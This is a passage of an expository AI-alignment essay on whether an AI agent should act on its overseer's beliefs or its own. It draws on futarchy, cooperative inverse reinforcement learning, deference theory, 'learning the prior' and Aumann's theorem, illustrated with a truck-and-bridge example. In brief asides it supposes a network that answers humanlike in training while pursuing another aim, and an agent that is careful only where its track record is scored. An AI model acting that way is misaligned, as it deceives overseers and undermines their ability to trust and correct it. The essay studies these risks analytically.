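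Hanson assumes that governments often adopt bad policies even when some people know better, that we can tell afterward whether a nation is doing well, and that betting markets are good at gathering information. As evidence for the last assumption, he cites orange juice futures, which have improved on government weather forecasts, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard, which beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. He wouldn't put the experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market pays anyone who corrects a wrong price, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through 33 design issues for a government that relied on such markets.

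To compare a policy with the alternative, the market needs two estimates of welfare, one with the policy and one without it. Traders can produce these conditional estimates through bets that the organizers cancel and refund if a bet's condition isn't met.

Critics object that such prices don't show what a policy would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a market on whether a country will suffer a nuclear attack if a certain candidate wins an election. Suppose that a hostile foreign leader staying in power would make both the attack and the candidate's win more likely. The price would then make the candidate look dangerous even if electing them had no effect on the risk.

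In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The organizers flip the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bought contracts on the other.

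Coin A is the better one to flip. But if traders expect someone to discover which way coin B always lands before the market closes, they should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizers will flip it, and the contract will pay 1 dollar. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyers will get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for B therefore has a 59% chance of making 10 cents and almost no risk of a loss, while a contract on A is worth only 60 cents. Dynomight also proved that, as long as the organizers cancel bets when the final price is too low, no payout scheme can make traders always bid what they believe.

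In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices would be badly biased in this example. He attributed the bias to new information coming out after traders set prices and someone then using it to decide. He had known about this problem since 1999 and thought it was avoidable. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends making the time of the decision clear, and either letting the market decide directly or letting people with the decision-makers' information trade. When the time is uncertain, one can hold a market before each possible decision time and include "wait" among the options. Hanson also suggests rejecting about 5% of approved proposals at random, which should give good estimates of what happens without a policy, though he acknowledges that the estimates for adopted policies could still be biased.

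An experiment by Bolton Bailey supports Hanson's diagnosis. Bailey ran a market on the two coins and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. Traders first bid B far above A, but by closing time the prices reflected which coin was better to flip. So market prices can guide decisions if the organizers take care over timing and information, though Dynomight is right that they don't do so automatically. An overseer who asks an AI agent for the probability of an outcome given a policy needs to take the same care, because the answer might reflect what adopting the policy would reveal rather than what it would cause.

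### Learning values in a cooperative game

In futarchy, the representatives have to write down what they value, whereas in value learning the agent infers $U_H$ for the overseer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in a robot that only watches people and adopts the goals it infers. First, if people want coffee in the morning, the robot might start wanting coffee itself, when it should help them get theirs. Second, the robot learns less from watching someone make coffee efficiently than from a good teacher, who would also explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

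Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. A number or list of numbers, $\theta$, describes the human's values. The rules are as follows:

1. Chance draws the initial state of the world and $\theta$ from a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$.
2. On each turn, both players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$.
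3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and see what the other did.
4. Chance draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and both actions, and the next turn begins.

The best pair of policies maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because the robot and the human receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach it to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two can achieve the best result when the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human's policy depends only on those and $\theta$ itself.

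In their example, the players make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ averages one sixth. By this estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

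A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5, but one who wants to teach it does better to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At $\theta = 0.49$, for example, making one of each reduces the value of the first turn by 0.02, but it leads the robot to make the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

The robot chooses its final act using its own beliefs about $\theta$. But the two players never disagree about anything else, since both see the state and know how actions change it, so the game doesn't test whether to use $P_H$ or $P_A$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) makes the game much faster to solve and no longer requires the human to be rational, but it does so by exploiting the human's full information. The game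 also assumes that both players describe the world in the same terms.

If the robot knows more about the world than the human, the natural extension is for it to learn $\theta$ from the human and use its own probabilities for everything else, which is the agent-belief rule. But to learn $U_H$ correctly, it still needs a good estimate of the human's beliefs, $P_H$, even if it never uses them to choose its actions. Suppose it watches the overseer drive onto the old bridge, which the overseer thinks is safe. If the robot gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of holding and assumes that the overseer does too, it will wrongly conclude that a quick crossing is worth more than 100 to them, or that they don't mind losing the truck.

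### Assisting people who misjudge the physics

In 2018, three computer scientists at Berkeley tested a system that estimated people's mistaken beliefs and then helped them achieve their aims under the true ones. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people act almost optimally by their own beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Their system first watches a person do tasks with known goals and looks for the physics under which the person's actions would have made the most sense. In their model, someone in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

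$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ measures how good the action looks under the physics the person believes in. Better-looking actions are more likely, but the person sometimes makes mistakes.

The system then helps with tasks whose goals it doesn't know. When the person presses a button, it predicts where they expect the press to take them and chooses the action that comes closest to this under the real physics:

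$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{person}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^H)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\big).$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the button the person pressed, and $T_{\text{person}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ give the probabilities of the next state under the believed and the real physics. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

The researchers first used simulated people whose beliefs they had set. Some moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. A standard method failed to learn these people's goals when it assumed they understood the controls, but succeeded when it used the system's estimate of their beliefs.

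Twelve volunteers with an average age of 24 then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice period, each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied which came first, so that practice wouldn't favor either condition. Before assisting each player, the system learned from earlier participants' unassisted rounds.

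People played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The system found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and a standard statistical test found both differences highly significant (F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for each). They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft stable. After playing, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

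| Statement | Average without assistance | Average with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The system often replaced the players' button presses with different actions, yet the players felt that the game did what they intended far more often with the system than without it. Mill would have expected this, since the players didn't want to crash. They also felt that they understood the game's physics better, although the system had made the game fit their expectations rather than correcting those expectations.

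The study has several limits as evidence for the agent-belief rule. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the researchers compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so some of the benefit may have come from flying more slowly. The researchers also gave the system the real physics, and it learned people's beliefs from tasks whose goals were already known. In the grid simulations, a rival method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. The researchers linked this to a theoretical result about the difficulty of inferring both from behavior.

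Later researchers have also inferred goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who lists every combination of a possible goal and initial state of the world. After each action, the observer multiplies each combination's weight by the probability that someone with that goal would act that way in that state. Someone who turns away from a bridge might want to reach the ferry dock or might know that the bridge is closed, and their next few turns would help the observer tell which. The model assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, which keeps the calculation manageable. It therefore suits an observer who knows less than the person, whereas the agent-belief rule is meant for an agent that knows more than the overseer.

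### Beliefs the overseer cannot check

Mill's rescuer relies on a completed bridge inspection, and Reddy and colleagues' system used the game's actual physics. An overseer often can't be as sure that an AI agent's beliefs are accurate. If the overseer can't check those beliefs, Demski's objection applies, and the overseer has no reason to let the agent act on them.

In the urgent crossing, taking the bridge instead of the ferry gains 4.5 on average if the agent's estimate of 0.95 is right, and loses 15 on average if the overseer's estimate of 0.3 is right. An overseer who is sure that one of the two estimates is right should want the agent to take the bridge only if they are more than about 77% confident in the agent's estimate. Under the agent-belief rule, the truck takes the bridge even if the overseer's confidence in that estimate is 1%.

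A defender of the rule could reply that nobody has checked the overseer's figure either, that the overseer has to act on some belief, and that an agent that has read every engineering report on the bridge is more likely to be right. This is a good answer to an overseer who demands proof, but the overseer can only judge who is more likely to be right by using their own beliefs, $P_H$. The reply therefore works only if $P_H$ already favors the agent.

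Futarchy suggests a better reply, that people can check beliefs without following the reasoning behind them. Voters don't have to understand why speculators expect a policy to work, because they can see who wins the bets. Likewise, an overseer could look at the bridges the agent gave a 0.2 chance of holding and count how many held. But if the truck takes the ferry whenever the agent gives a low figure, nobody finds out whether those bridges would have held unless other people cross them. Betting markets have the same gap, because organizers cancel the bets on rejected policies. A good record on ordinary bridges is also weak evidence that the agent will be right about an unprecedented decision, where superior knowledge might matter most.

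The objection has less force when the agent's beliefs favor the cautious option. If Mill's rescuer turns a man back from the bridge, the man can still inspect it and cross tomorrow. In the original truck example, taking the ferry is better by 18 on average if the agent's 0.2 is right, and worse by only 3 if the overseer's 0.9 is right. The overseer should want the agent to take the ferry if they are more than about 14% confident in the agent's figure, even though they can't check it and think it is probably wrong.

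## The case for using the agent's beliefs only where the overseer trusts them

Under the trusted-belief rule, whose beliefs are used depends on the overseer's confidence in the agent. In the comments under *Policy Alignment*, Demski told Dai that he suspected there was "something non-obvious to be said" about how far $P_H$ trusts other sets of beliefs. Philosophers have since worked out much of this by studying deference, or when one person should let another's opinions replace or guide their own.

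### Experts who doubt themselves

The standard account of deference is the Reflection principle: on learning what an expert believes, believe the same. For any set of probabilities $\rho$ that the agent might turn out to have,

$$P_H(\cdot \mid P_A = \rho) = \rho.$$

An overseer who satisfies this principle, and learns that the agent gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of holding, will also give it 0.2.

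Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why Reflection fails for modest experts, meaning experts who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose an overseer decides to defer to the best bridge engineer in a firm, whoever that is. The best is Ann, but she is only 80% sure of this. On the supposition that Ann is the best, the overseer is certain that she is. On that same supposition, Reflection requires the overseer to adopt all of Ann's opinions, including her 80% confidence that she is the best. The overseer can't be both 100% and 80% sure of the same thing, so nobody can follow Reflection while allowing that the expert might be modest. This is a serious limitation for AI, since a good agent should sometimes doubt its own reading of the evidence.

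Some philosophers amend the principle to New Reflection, under which one adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This removes the contradiction but still allows deference to an expert who gives bad advice. For example, suppose an expert gives every sound bridge a 0.2 chance of being sound and every unsound bridge a 0.8 chance. An overseer who starts out giving each bridge a 0.5 chance can satisfy New Reflection, because an expert who learned which opinion they held could work out the truth from it. But the expert's actual advice is always wrong. If a correct bet wins 1 dollar and an incorrect one loses 1, following the expert loses a dollar every time, while always betting on "sound" breaks even on average.

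### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. To defer to an expert, on their view, is to prefer that any decision be made with the expert's probabilities and one's own utilities. They proved that this is equivalent to total trust, which they define with a formula. For every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_H\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_A[X] \ge t\big] \ge t.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_H[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}_A[X]$ are the overseer's and the agent's estimates of $X$, the averages of its possible values weighted by $P_H$ and $P_A$. If the overseer learns that the agent's estimate is at least $t$, their own estimate must be at least $t$ too, though the two needn't match. The formula also implies the same condition with "at most" in place of "at least".

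The truck example shows why such an overseer would let the agent decide. Let $X$ be how much better the bridge is than the ferry, which is 6 if the bridge holds and −24 if it collapses. Leaving ties aside, the agent takes the bridge when its estimate of $X$ is above zero. Letting the agent decide differs from always taking the ferry only when the agent favors the bridge, and in those cases a trusting overseer expects the bridge to be at least as good. It differs from always taking the bridge only when the agent favors the ferry, and then the overseer expects the ferry to be at least as good. So the overseer expects letting the agent decide to be at least as good as either fixed choice. The same result holds with more options, though the proof is harder.

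Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough to justify deferring to their decisions. Dorst conjectured in 2020 that a condition of this kind would be enough, but his coauthors Husic and Fitelson found a counterexample by computer. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states is true. The overseer gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so they value the bet at −0.26 and would decline it. Every set of probabilities they think the expert might hold makes the bet worth at least 0.3, so the expert is sure to accept it. Yet the overseer trusts the expert on every yes-or-no question, in the sense that whenever they learn the expert gives a statement a probability of at least $t$, their own probability for it is also at least $t$. An agent's good record on yes-or-no questions may therefore not justify letting it make decisions with three or more possible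 outcomes.

Dorst and colleagues proved that an overseer totally trusts an agent's estimate of a quantity exactly when they expect it to be more accurate than their own by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if people expect to score best by reporting what they really think. Expecting the agent to be more accurate by one such measure isn't enough. For example, the Brier score, which forecasters often use, is the squared gap between a probability and the truth (1 or 0). An overseer can expect the agent to get a better Brier score than their own on every statement and still not trust it, even on yes-or-no questions.

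### Trusting a forecaster about rain

Most expertise is limited. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. An overseer can trust an expert on only one question by applying the formula and its mirror image only to quantities that depend on the answer to that question. The trusted-belief rule requires this local trust because the overseer adopts $P_A$ one question at a time.

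Levinstein's example is a forecaster named Alice, who is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% confident of rain. A listener who hasn't heard her forecast gives rain a 40% chance. On learning that Alice is at least 75% confident, the listener moves to 75%. But on learning that she is exactly 75% confident, they move only to 70%, because they think she is a little overconfident at that level. These counts for 200 days fit his figures:

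| Alice's confidence in rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 50 | 35 |
| 25% | 120 | 35 |
| 0% | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a daily bet wins 28 dollars if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 72%. The listener, who puts the chance at 40%, would decline every day and win nothing. Alice would take the bet on 60 days, winning 1,260 dollars on the 45 rainy days and losing 1,080 on the 15 dry ones, for a gain of 180. The listener is better off letting her decide, even though they think her 75% is too high. They would do even better by hearing each forecast and betting only when she is certain, which wins 280 dollars.

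The listener violates Reflection here even if Alice has no doubts about her own expertise, so modest experts aren't the only ones a person can trust without copying. In 2021, Dorst and colleagues showed that anyone who wants an expert to make all the decisions that depend on a question must totally trust the expert on it, but they could only conjecture the converse. The argument from the truck example does establish the converse for choices between two options, like Alice's bet.

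### When the overseer's beliefs favor using the agent's

"Do whatever is best by $P_A$" is a policy, so the overseer-belief rule can score it. An overseer with total trust expects it to do at least as well as any fixed act, and will therefore choose it over deciding alone. Demski reached the same conclusion informally when he allowed his agent to use any algorithm the overseer trusted more than themselves. The overseer-belief rule and the agent-belief rule therefore conflict mainly where trust is missing. In the urgent crossing, the overseer knows that the agent's figure is 0.95 and still holds to 0.3, which an overseer with total trust couldn't do.

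However, the two rules can conflict even under total trust. The overseer-belief rule compares every available policy, including those that treat the agent's probabilities as evidence. Alice's listener would choose to bet only when Alice is certain, which differs from Alice's own choice on 50 of 200 days. The conflict disappears if the overseer satisfies Reflection on the question, or must choose between the two sets of probabilities before seeing the agent's.

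The result also assumes that the agent decides by the overseer's utilities. If the agent correctly gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of holding but wrongly thinks the overseer values a quick crossing at more than 100, it will send the truck over the bridge. Trusting the agent's beliefs does not protect the overseer from an agent that has misread $U_H$ or is pursuing something else.

The result also does not cover problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, an overseer who is certain that the agent knows the digit still expects, by $P_H$, that a policy of paying will do better than a policy of acting on $P_A$. So Demski's first case against the agent-belief rule holds even when the overseer completely trusts the agent's knowledge.

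The proofs also make the more technical assumptions that the number of possible states is finite and that the overseer and the agent assign probabilities to the same states.

### Learning a prior from data too large to read

Overseers could trust an agent's beliefs more easily if they could share its knowledge. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains that without that knowledge, overseers may approve plans that look good to them but have serious bad consequences. People can't simply train a model to answer every question truthfully, because they can only train it on questions they can answer.

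Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to update human beliefs on more data than any person could read. An ordinary neural network trained on past cases predicts new ones according to its own inductive biases, tendencies to fit some patterns rather than others. These amount to a prior that nobody chose. Christiano wanted the predictions to rest on a human prior, and described roughly this procedure:

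1. Draft a background text, $Z$, containing general claims, rules of thumb and estimates.
2. Ask a person how plausible $Z$ is before they have seen the data.
3. Show people individual cases, $x$, and ask them to predict each outcome, $y$, on the assumption that $Z$ is true. Train a network to imitate these predictions, so that it can make them for all the past cases.
4. Revise $Z$ to make the following total as large as possible:

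$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

5. Give people the best $Z$, ask them to predict a random sample of the new cases, and train a network to imitate them on the rest.

Nobody has to consider more than one case at a time. People use old cases to make predictions about new ones, and the networks only extend those predictions to similar cases.

For example, one text might blame most bridge collapses on rust and another on wind. Suppose a person finds the rust text nine times as plausible at first. If readers of the rust text give each bridge's actual outcome a probability of 0.6, and readers of the wind text give it 0.7, the wind text overtakes the rust text after 15 bridges, because $(0.7/0.6)^{15}$ is about 10. With thousands of bridges on record, even a text that the person first found very implausible could win.

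Christiano saw two main obstacles. Finding the best $Z$ might be much harder than training an ordinary network, and the predictions would be no better than those of a person with a few pages of notes. Better predictions might require a $Z$ as large as a library. People could consult it through another model, or listen to two models debate a case and quote the relevant passages.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that making predictions from such a library is easier than judging whether the whole library is plausible, since any one case should need only a few passages. If the library contains 1,000 independent claims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Real claims depend on each other in ways no one could keep track of. The researcher Geoffrey Irving considered calculating the probability of the whole library from small groups of claims, but the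 *Notes* use a four-sided die to show that this can't work in general. Take the claims that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each pair of claims is true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is "2 or 3" instead, each pair is still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could therefore use the figures for pairs to make an impossible library look plausible.

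Even with better background texts, a network might give humanlike answers during training while pursuing some other aim, and later stop giving them.

About a year after the proposal, Christiano had moved away from a separate library and thought that $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself. In April 2022, Irving thought $Z$ would likely be the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *Notes* suggest that the proposal might then become a form of interpretability research, which tries to find out what a network has learned by examining its internals. Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said on a podcast that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. An overseer therefore can't yet rely on this method to absorb an agent's knowledge, and has to decide how to act while disagreements remain.

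### Asking the overseer, or requiring both to agree

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* said that, if forced to choose a design now, they would have the agent maximize $U_H$ by its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice diverged too much from what the overseer's beliefs favored. A natural measure of divergence is how much the overseer would expect to lose from the agent's choice. By the overseer's beliefs, the expected loss is 3 for taking the ferry in the original truck example and 15 for taking the bridge in the urgent crossing. An agent that asked whenever the expected loss exceeded 5 would take the ferry without asking but would ask before taking the bridge.

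This design uses the agent's knowledge freely when the overseer would think little is at stake, and gives the agent a chance to explain itself when the overseer would think much is. But the agent needs a good estimate of $P_H$ to notice the divergence, and small losses can add up. A hundred unannounced choices, each with a loss of 3 by the overseer's estimate, would lose 300 in total. The agent also needs a fallback for when there is no time to ask. If it falls back on the overseer's beliefs, it takes the ferry in the urgent crossing, as Demski wanted.

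Economists have proposed a way to avoid choosing between conflicting beliefs. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) describes two men who disagree about whether a pillow has a natural filling. Joe puts the chance at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. They bet 100 dollars and agree to cut the pillow open, with the winner paying 50 dollars to replace it. Each man expects to gain 35 dollars, so both want the bet. But whoever is right, together they lose the 50 dollars spent on replacing the pillow.

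Under their belief-neutral criterion, an observer doesn't have to decide whose belief is correct. The reasonable beliefs include Joe's, Bob's and every weighted average of the two. One option is better than another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under all of these beliefs and higher under at least one. Not betting is better than betting by this criterion.

For the truck, the reasonable beliefs would run from the agent's 0.2 to the overseer's 0.9. Suppose leaving the truck where it is has a value of 0. The ferry is worth 4 under every reasonable belief, so it passes. The bridge is worth 7 at one end of the range and −14 at the other, so it fails. In the urgent crossing, where the agent is more optimistic than the overseer, the bridge is worth between −11 and 8.5, so it fails again and the truck goes by ferry both times.

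Expected utility is linear in the probability, so an option that beats staying put under both $P_H$ and $P_A$ also beats it under every probability in between. In effect, the criterion gives the overseer and the agent a veto each. The agent's knowledge can prevent a risky crossing, but it can't justify one that fails under the overseer's beliefs. If the ferry crew is on strike, the truck stays where it is, however good the agent's reasons for its probability of 0.95.

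When the criterion gives no verdict, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise policymakers not to intervene in the market. An AI agent may have no such neutral option, because staying where it is beside a rising river could be the worst choice. Brunnermeier and colleagues also designed the criterion for conflicts within a group rather than for one person's decision. For a single decision-maker, they point to Bewley's theory, in which someone who holds several sets of probabilities leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them.

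Someone still has to decide which beliefs are reasonable. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner widen the range or exclude beliefs the planner knows to be wrong, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies how a planner should choose when everyone's beliefs might be distorted. An overseer who excludes the agent's figure is using the overseer-belief rule again, and one who excludes their own is using the agent-belief rule, so the overseer's trust in the agent matters here too.

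### Treating the agent's answer as evidence

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange approaches the problem without numbers, asking what people should do when an AI system is more reliable than human experts. According to the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons entirely. The main argument for this view is that if the system's track record shows it is usually right where the user is wrong, mixing in the user's judgment will only lower accuracy.

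Lange objects that the system may lack a fact the user has, and that its success tempts users to assume it has taken everything into account. The system may also show none of the hesitation that warns people when a human expert is working beyond their expertise. A doctor who adopts the system's diagnosis without an explanation also gives up their own reasons and gets no new ones.

Lange would have users treat the system's answer as one reason among others, and defer to it by default. They would withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, if the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

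The case of Alice's listener shows what is wrong with the track-record argument. Alice is the better forecaster, but the listener's 70% is a better estimate than her 75% because the listener knows something about her overconfidence. Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment is a good policy only for someone who can't combine the two. Lange's conditions are also more practical than total trust, since a user can check them without assigning probabilities to everything the system might believe. The physicists who tested Astra faced a conflict between comparably reliable authorities, and they were right to go back to the calculations. But Lange doesn't say how much weight the system's answer should have once one of the conditions applies. An overseer with a truck at the river still has to choose a route, and "withhold deference" then means acting on $P_H$.

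### Trusting the wrong agent

Overseers can be mistaken about whom to trust. The results of Dorst and colleagues concern what a trusting overseer expects, which may differ from what happens. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 bridges a 0.95 chance of holding, the overseer trusts it, and only 30 hold. Sending a truck over each bridge yields a total of 30 × 10 + 70 × (−20) = −1,100, while using the ferry would have yielded 400. An overseer who had relied on their own probability of 0.3 would have chosen the ferry every time.

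This is a weakness of the trusted-belief rule, but switching to either of the other rules wouldn't remove it. Under the agent-belief rule, the trucks cross the same bridges whether or not the overseer trusts the agent. Under the overseer-belief rule, misplaced trust is already part of $P_H$ and leads to the same policy. Judging by the beliefs the overseer would endorse after long reflection might remove some errors, but someone would first have to find out what those beliefs are.

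The overseer can at least revise their trust in response to evidence. Suppose they start out 99% confident that the agent's 0.95 is right and 1% confident that their own 0.3 is. A collapse is 14 times as likely if the 0.3 is right, so after one collapse their confidence in the agent falls to about 88%. After a second it falls to about 34%, well below the 77% that the urgent crossing requires, so they go back to the ferry.

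That correction works only if the overseer can see the agent's mistakes and survive them. An agent with an incentive to look trustworthy might be careful only with the bridges that count toward its track record, and some decisions allow no second attempt. The overseer's utilities provide some protection, because the more the overseer could lose, the more confident in the agent they need to be. If losing the truck were worth −100 instead of −20, the bridge would beat the ferry by only 0.5 under the agent's probability of 0.95, and would be worse by 71 under the overseer's 0.3. The overseer would then need to be more than 99.3% confident in the agent to choose the bridge, so an overseer who was 99% confident would take the ferry from the start.

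## Whether the overseer and the agent start from the same prior

Much of the conflict between $P_H$ and $P_A$ disappears if the overseer and the agent started from a common prior and so differ only in the evidence they have seen. In that case, an overseer judging by their own beliefs wants the agent to act on the agent's beliefs. The proof is short and also shows when the result fails.

### When the agent has only seen more evidence

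Let $P$ be the common prior, and let $e$ stand for the evidence the agent might receive, such as a warning from the strain sensor or the absence of one. A policy $\pi$ assigns an act $\pi(e)$ to each $e$. The overseer hasn't seen the evidence, so $P_H$ is still $P$, and the overseer scores a policy by

$$\sum_{e} P(e) \sum_{s} P(s \mid e, \pi(e))\, U_H(s).$$

The act the agent would take after a warning appears only in the term for a warning, and the act it would take otherwise appears only in the other term. The overseer can therefore make the whole sum as large as possible by solving a separate problem for each piece of evidence:

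$$\pi^*(e) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid e, a)\, U_H(s).$$

The factor $P(e)$ doesn't affect which act scores highest, because it multiplies every act's score by the same positive number. The remaining factor, $P(s \mid e, a)$, is the common prior updated on $e$, which is $P_A$, the belief of an agent that has seen $e$. The overseer-belief rule and the agent-belief rule therefore choose the same act.

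With the 0.9 prior, the sensor gives a warning with probability 0.1125. Taking the ferry after a warning adds 0.1125 × 4 = 0.45 to a policy's score, while taking the bridge adds 0.1125 × (−14) = −1.575. Without a warning, the bridge adds 8.575 and the ferry adds 3.55. The best policy therefore takes the ferry after a warning and the bridge otherwise, and it scores 0.45 + 8.575 = 9.025.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) states the same property for an agent that acts many times and whose early acts affect what it observes later. Working backward from the last step gives the best act after each history, and that act doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different history.

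### When one situation depends on another

The split fails if the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as in counterfactual mugging. The whole policy then appears in every term, so the overseer can't solve the terms one at a time.

Suppose the bridge's owner reads the agent's program and, on days without a warning, gives a discount worth 3 to any truck that would cross even after a warning. Under the common prior, always crossing is now worth 7.0 + 0.8875 × 3 = 9.66 and heeding the sensor is still worth 9.03, so the overseer prefers always crossing. But once an agent has updated on a warning, it considers the ferry better by 18 and takes it. The two rules conflict even though both parties started from the same prior. They would agree again if the agent also chose its whole policy by that prior.

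Such cases could matter for software, since people can copy or simulate a program. Critch knew of no equivalent of the splitting property for agents in that position.

### What can make the priors differ

The overseer and the agent might start with different priors. This is often harmless if the evidence is strong. With the sensor's error rates, anyone whose prior that the bridge is safe is between about 0.29 and 0.993 will cross if the sensor gives no warning and take the ferry if it does. An agent that started at 0.5 would follow this policy, which is also the best one under the overseer's prior of 0.9. An agent that started at 0.2 would reach only 0.71 after no warning, below the 0.8 it needs to cross, so it would always take the ferry. The overseer values always taking the ferry at 4.0, compared with 9.0 for the best policy.

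A designer could remove this kind of difference by giving the agent $P_H$ as its prior, as *Policy Alignment* in effect recommends, provided the agent can learn $P_H$. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming the human and the robot share a prior.

The overseer and the agent can also differ in mathematical knowledge. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so if an overseer gives a digit of pi a 0.5 chance of being odd, we can't explain this by saying that the overseer shares the agent's prior but has seen less evidence. Kosoy's approach, in which the agent observes the output of a computer, can restore a common prior for calculations the agent makes after it starts. It doesn't help if the agent's prior already included the digits.

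The agent might also consider hypotheses the overseer has never thought of, such as wind shaking the bridge apart. The overseer then can't update on a vibration recording as the agent does, so the agent's extra knowledge isn't just extra evidence.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

If the overseer and the agent share a prior, talking should eventually remove their disagreements. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

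The proof resembles the derivation above. Suppose it is common knowledge that the agent gives the bridge a probability of 0.2. Then some set of possible states, $C$, contains the true state, and the agent's probability would be 0.2 in every state in $C$. The agent's possible observations divide $C$ into pieces. The bridge has a probability of 0.2 on each piece, so its probability on $C$ as a whole is also 0.2. By the same argument, the overseer's figure, $q$, is also the bridge's probability on $C$. Since both calculations use the same prior, $q$ must be 0.2.

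Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people who start by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not bring them to the same estimate, but further exchanges will.

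Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and each knows both numbers. They still disagree because one isn't sure that the other knows both.

The theorem helps diagnose the urgent crossing, where the agent reports 0.95 and the overseer stays at 0.3. If the two can talk openly for long enough and the gap remains, either their priors differ or someone has reasoned badly. But the theorem also assumes that each knows how the other's beliefs depend on evidence. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, gives examples in which people share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, and still disagree. An overseer who can't tell what prior a trained network has might be in a similar position, even if that prior matches their own.

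### Whether rational people must share a prior

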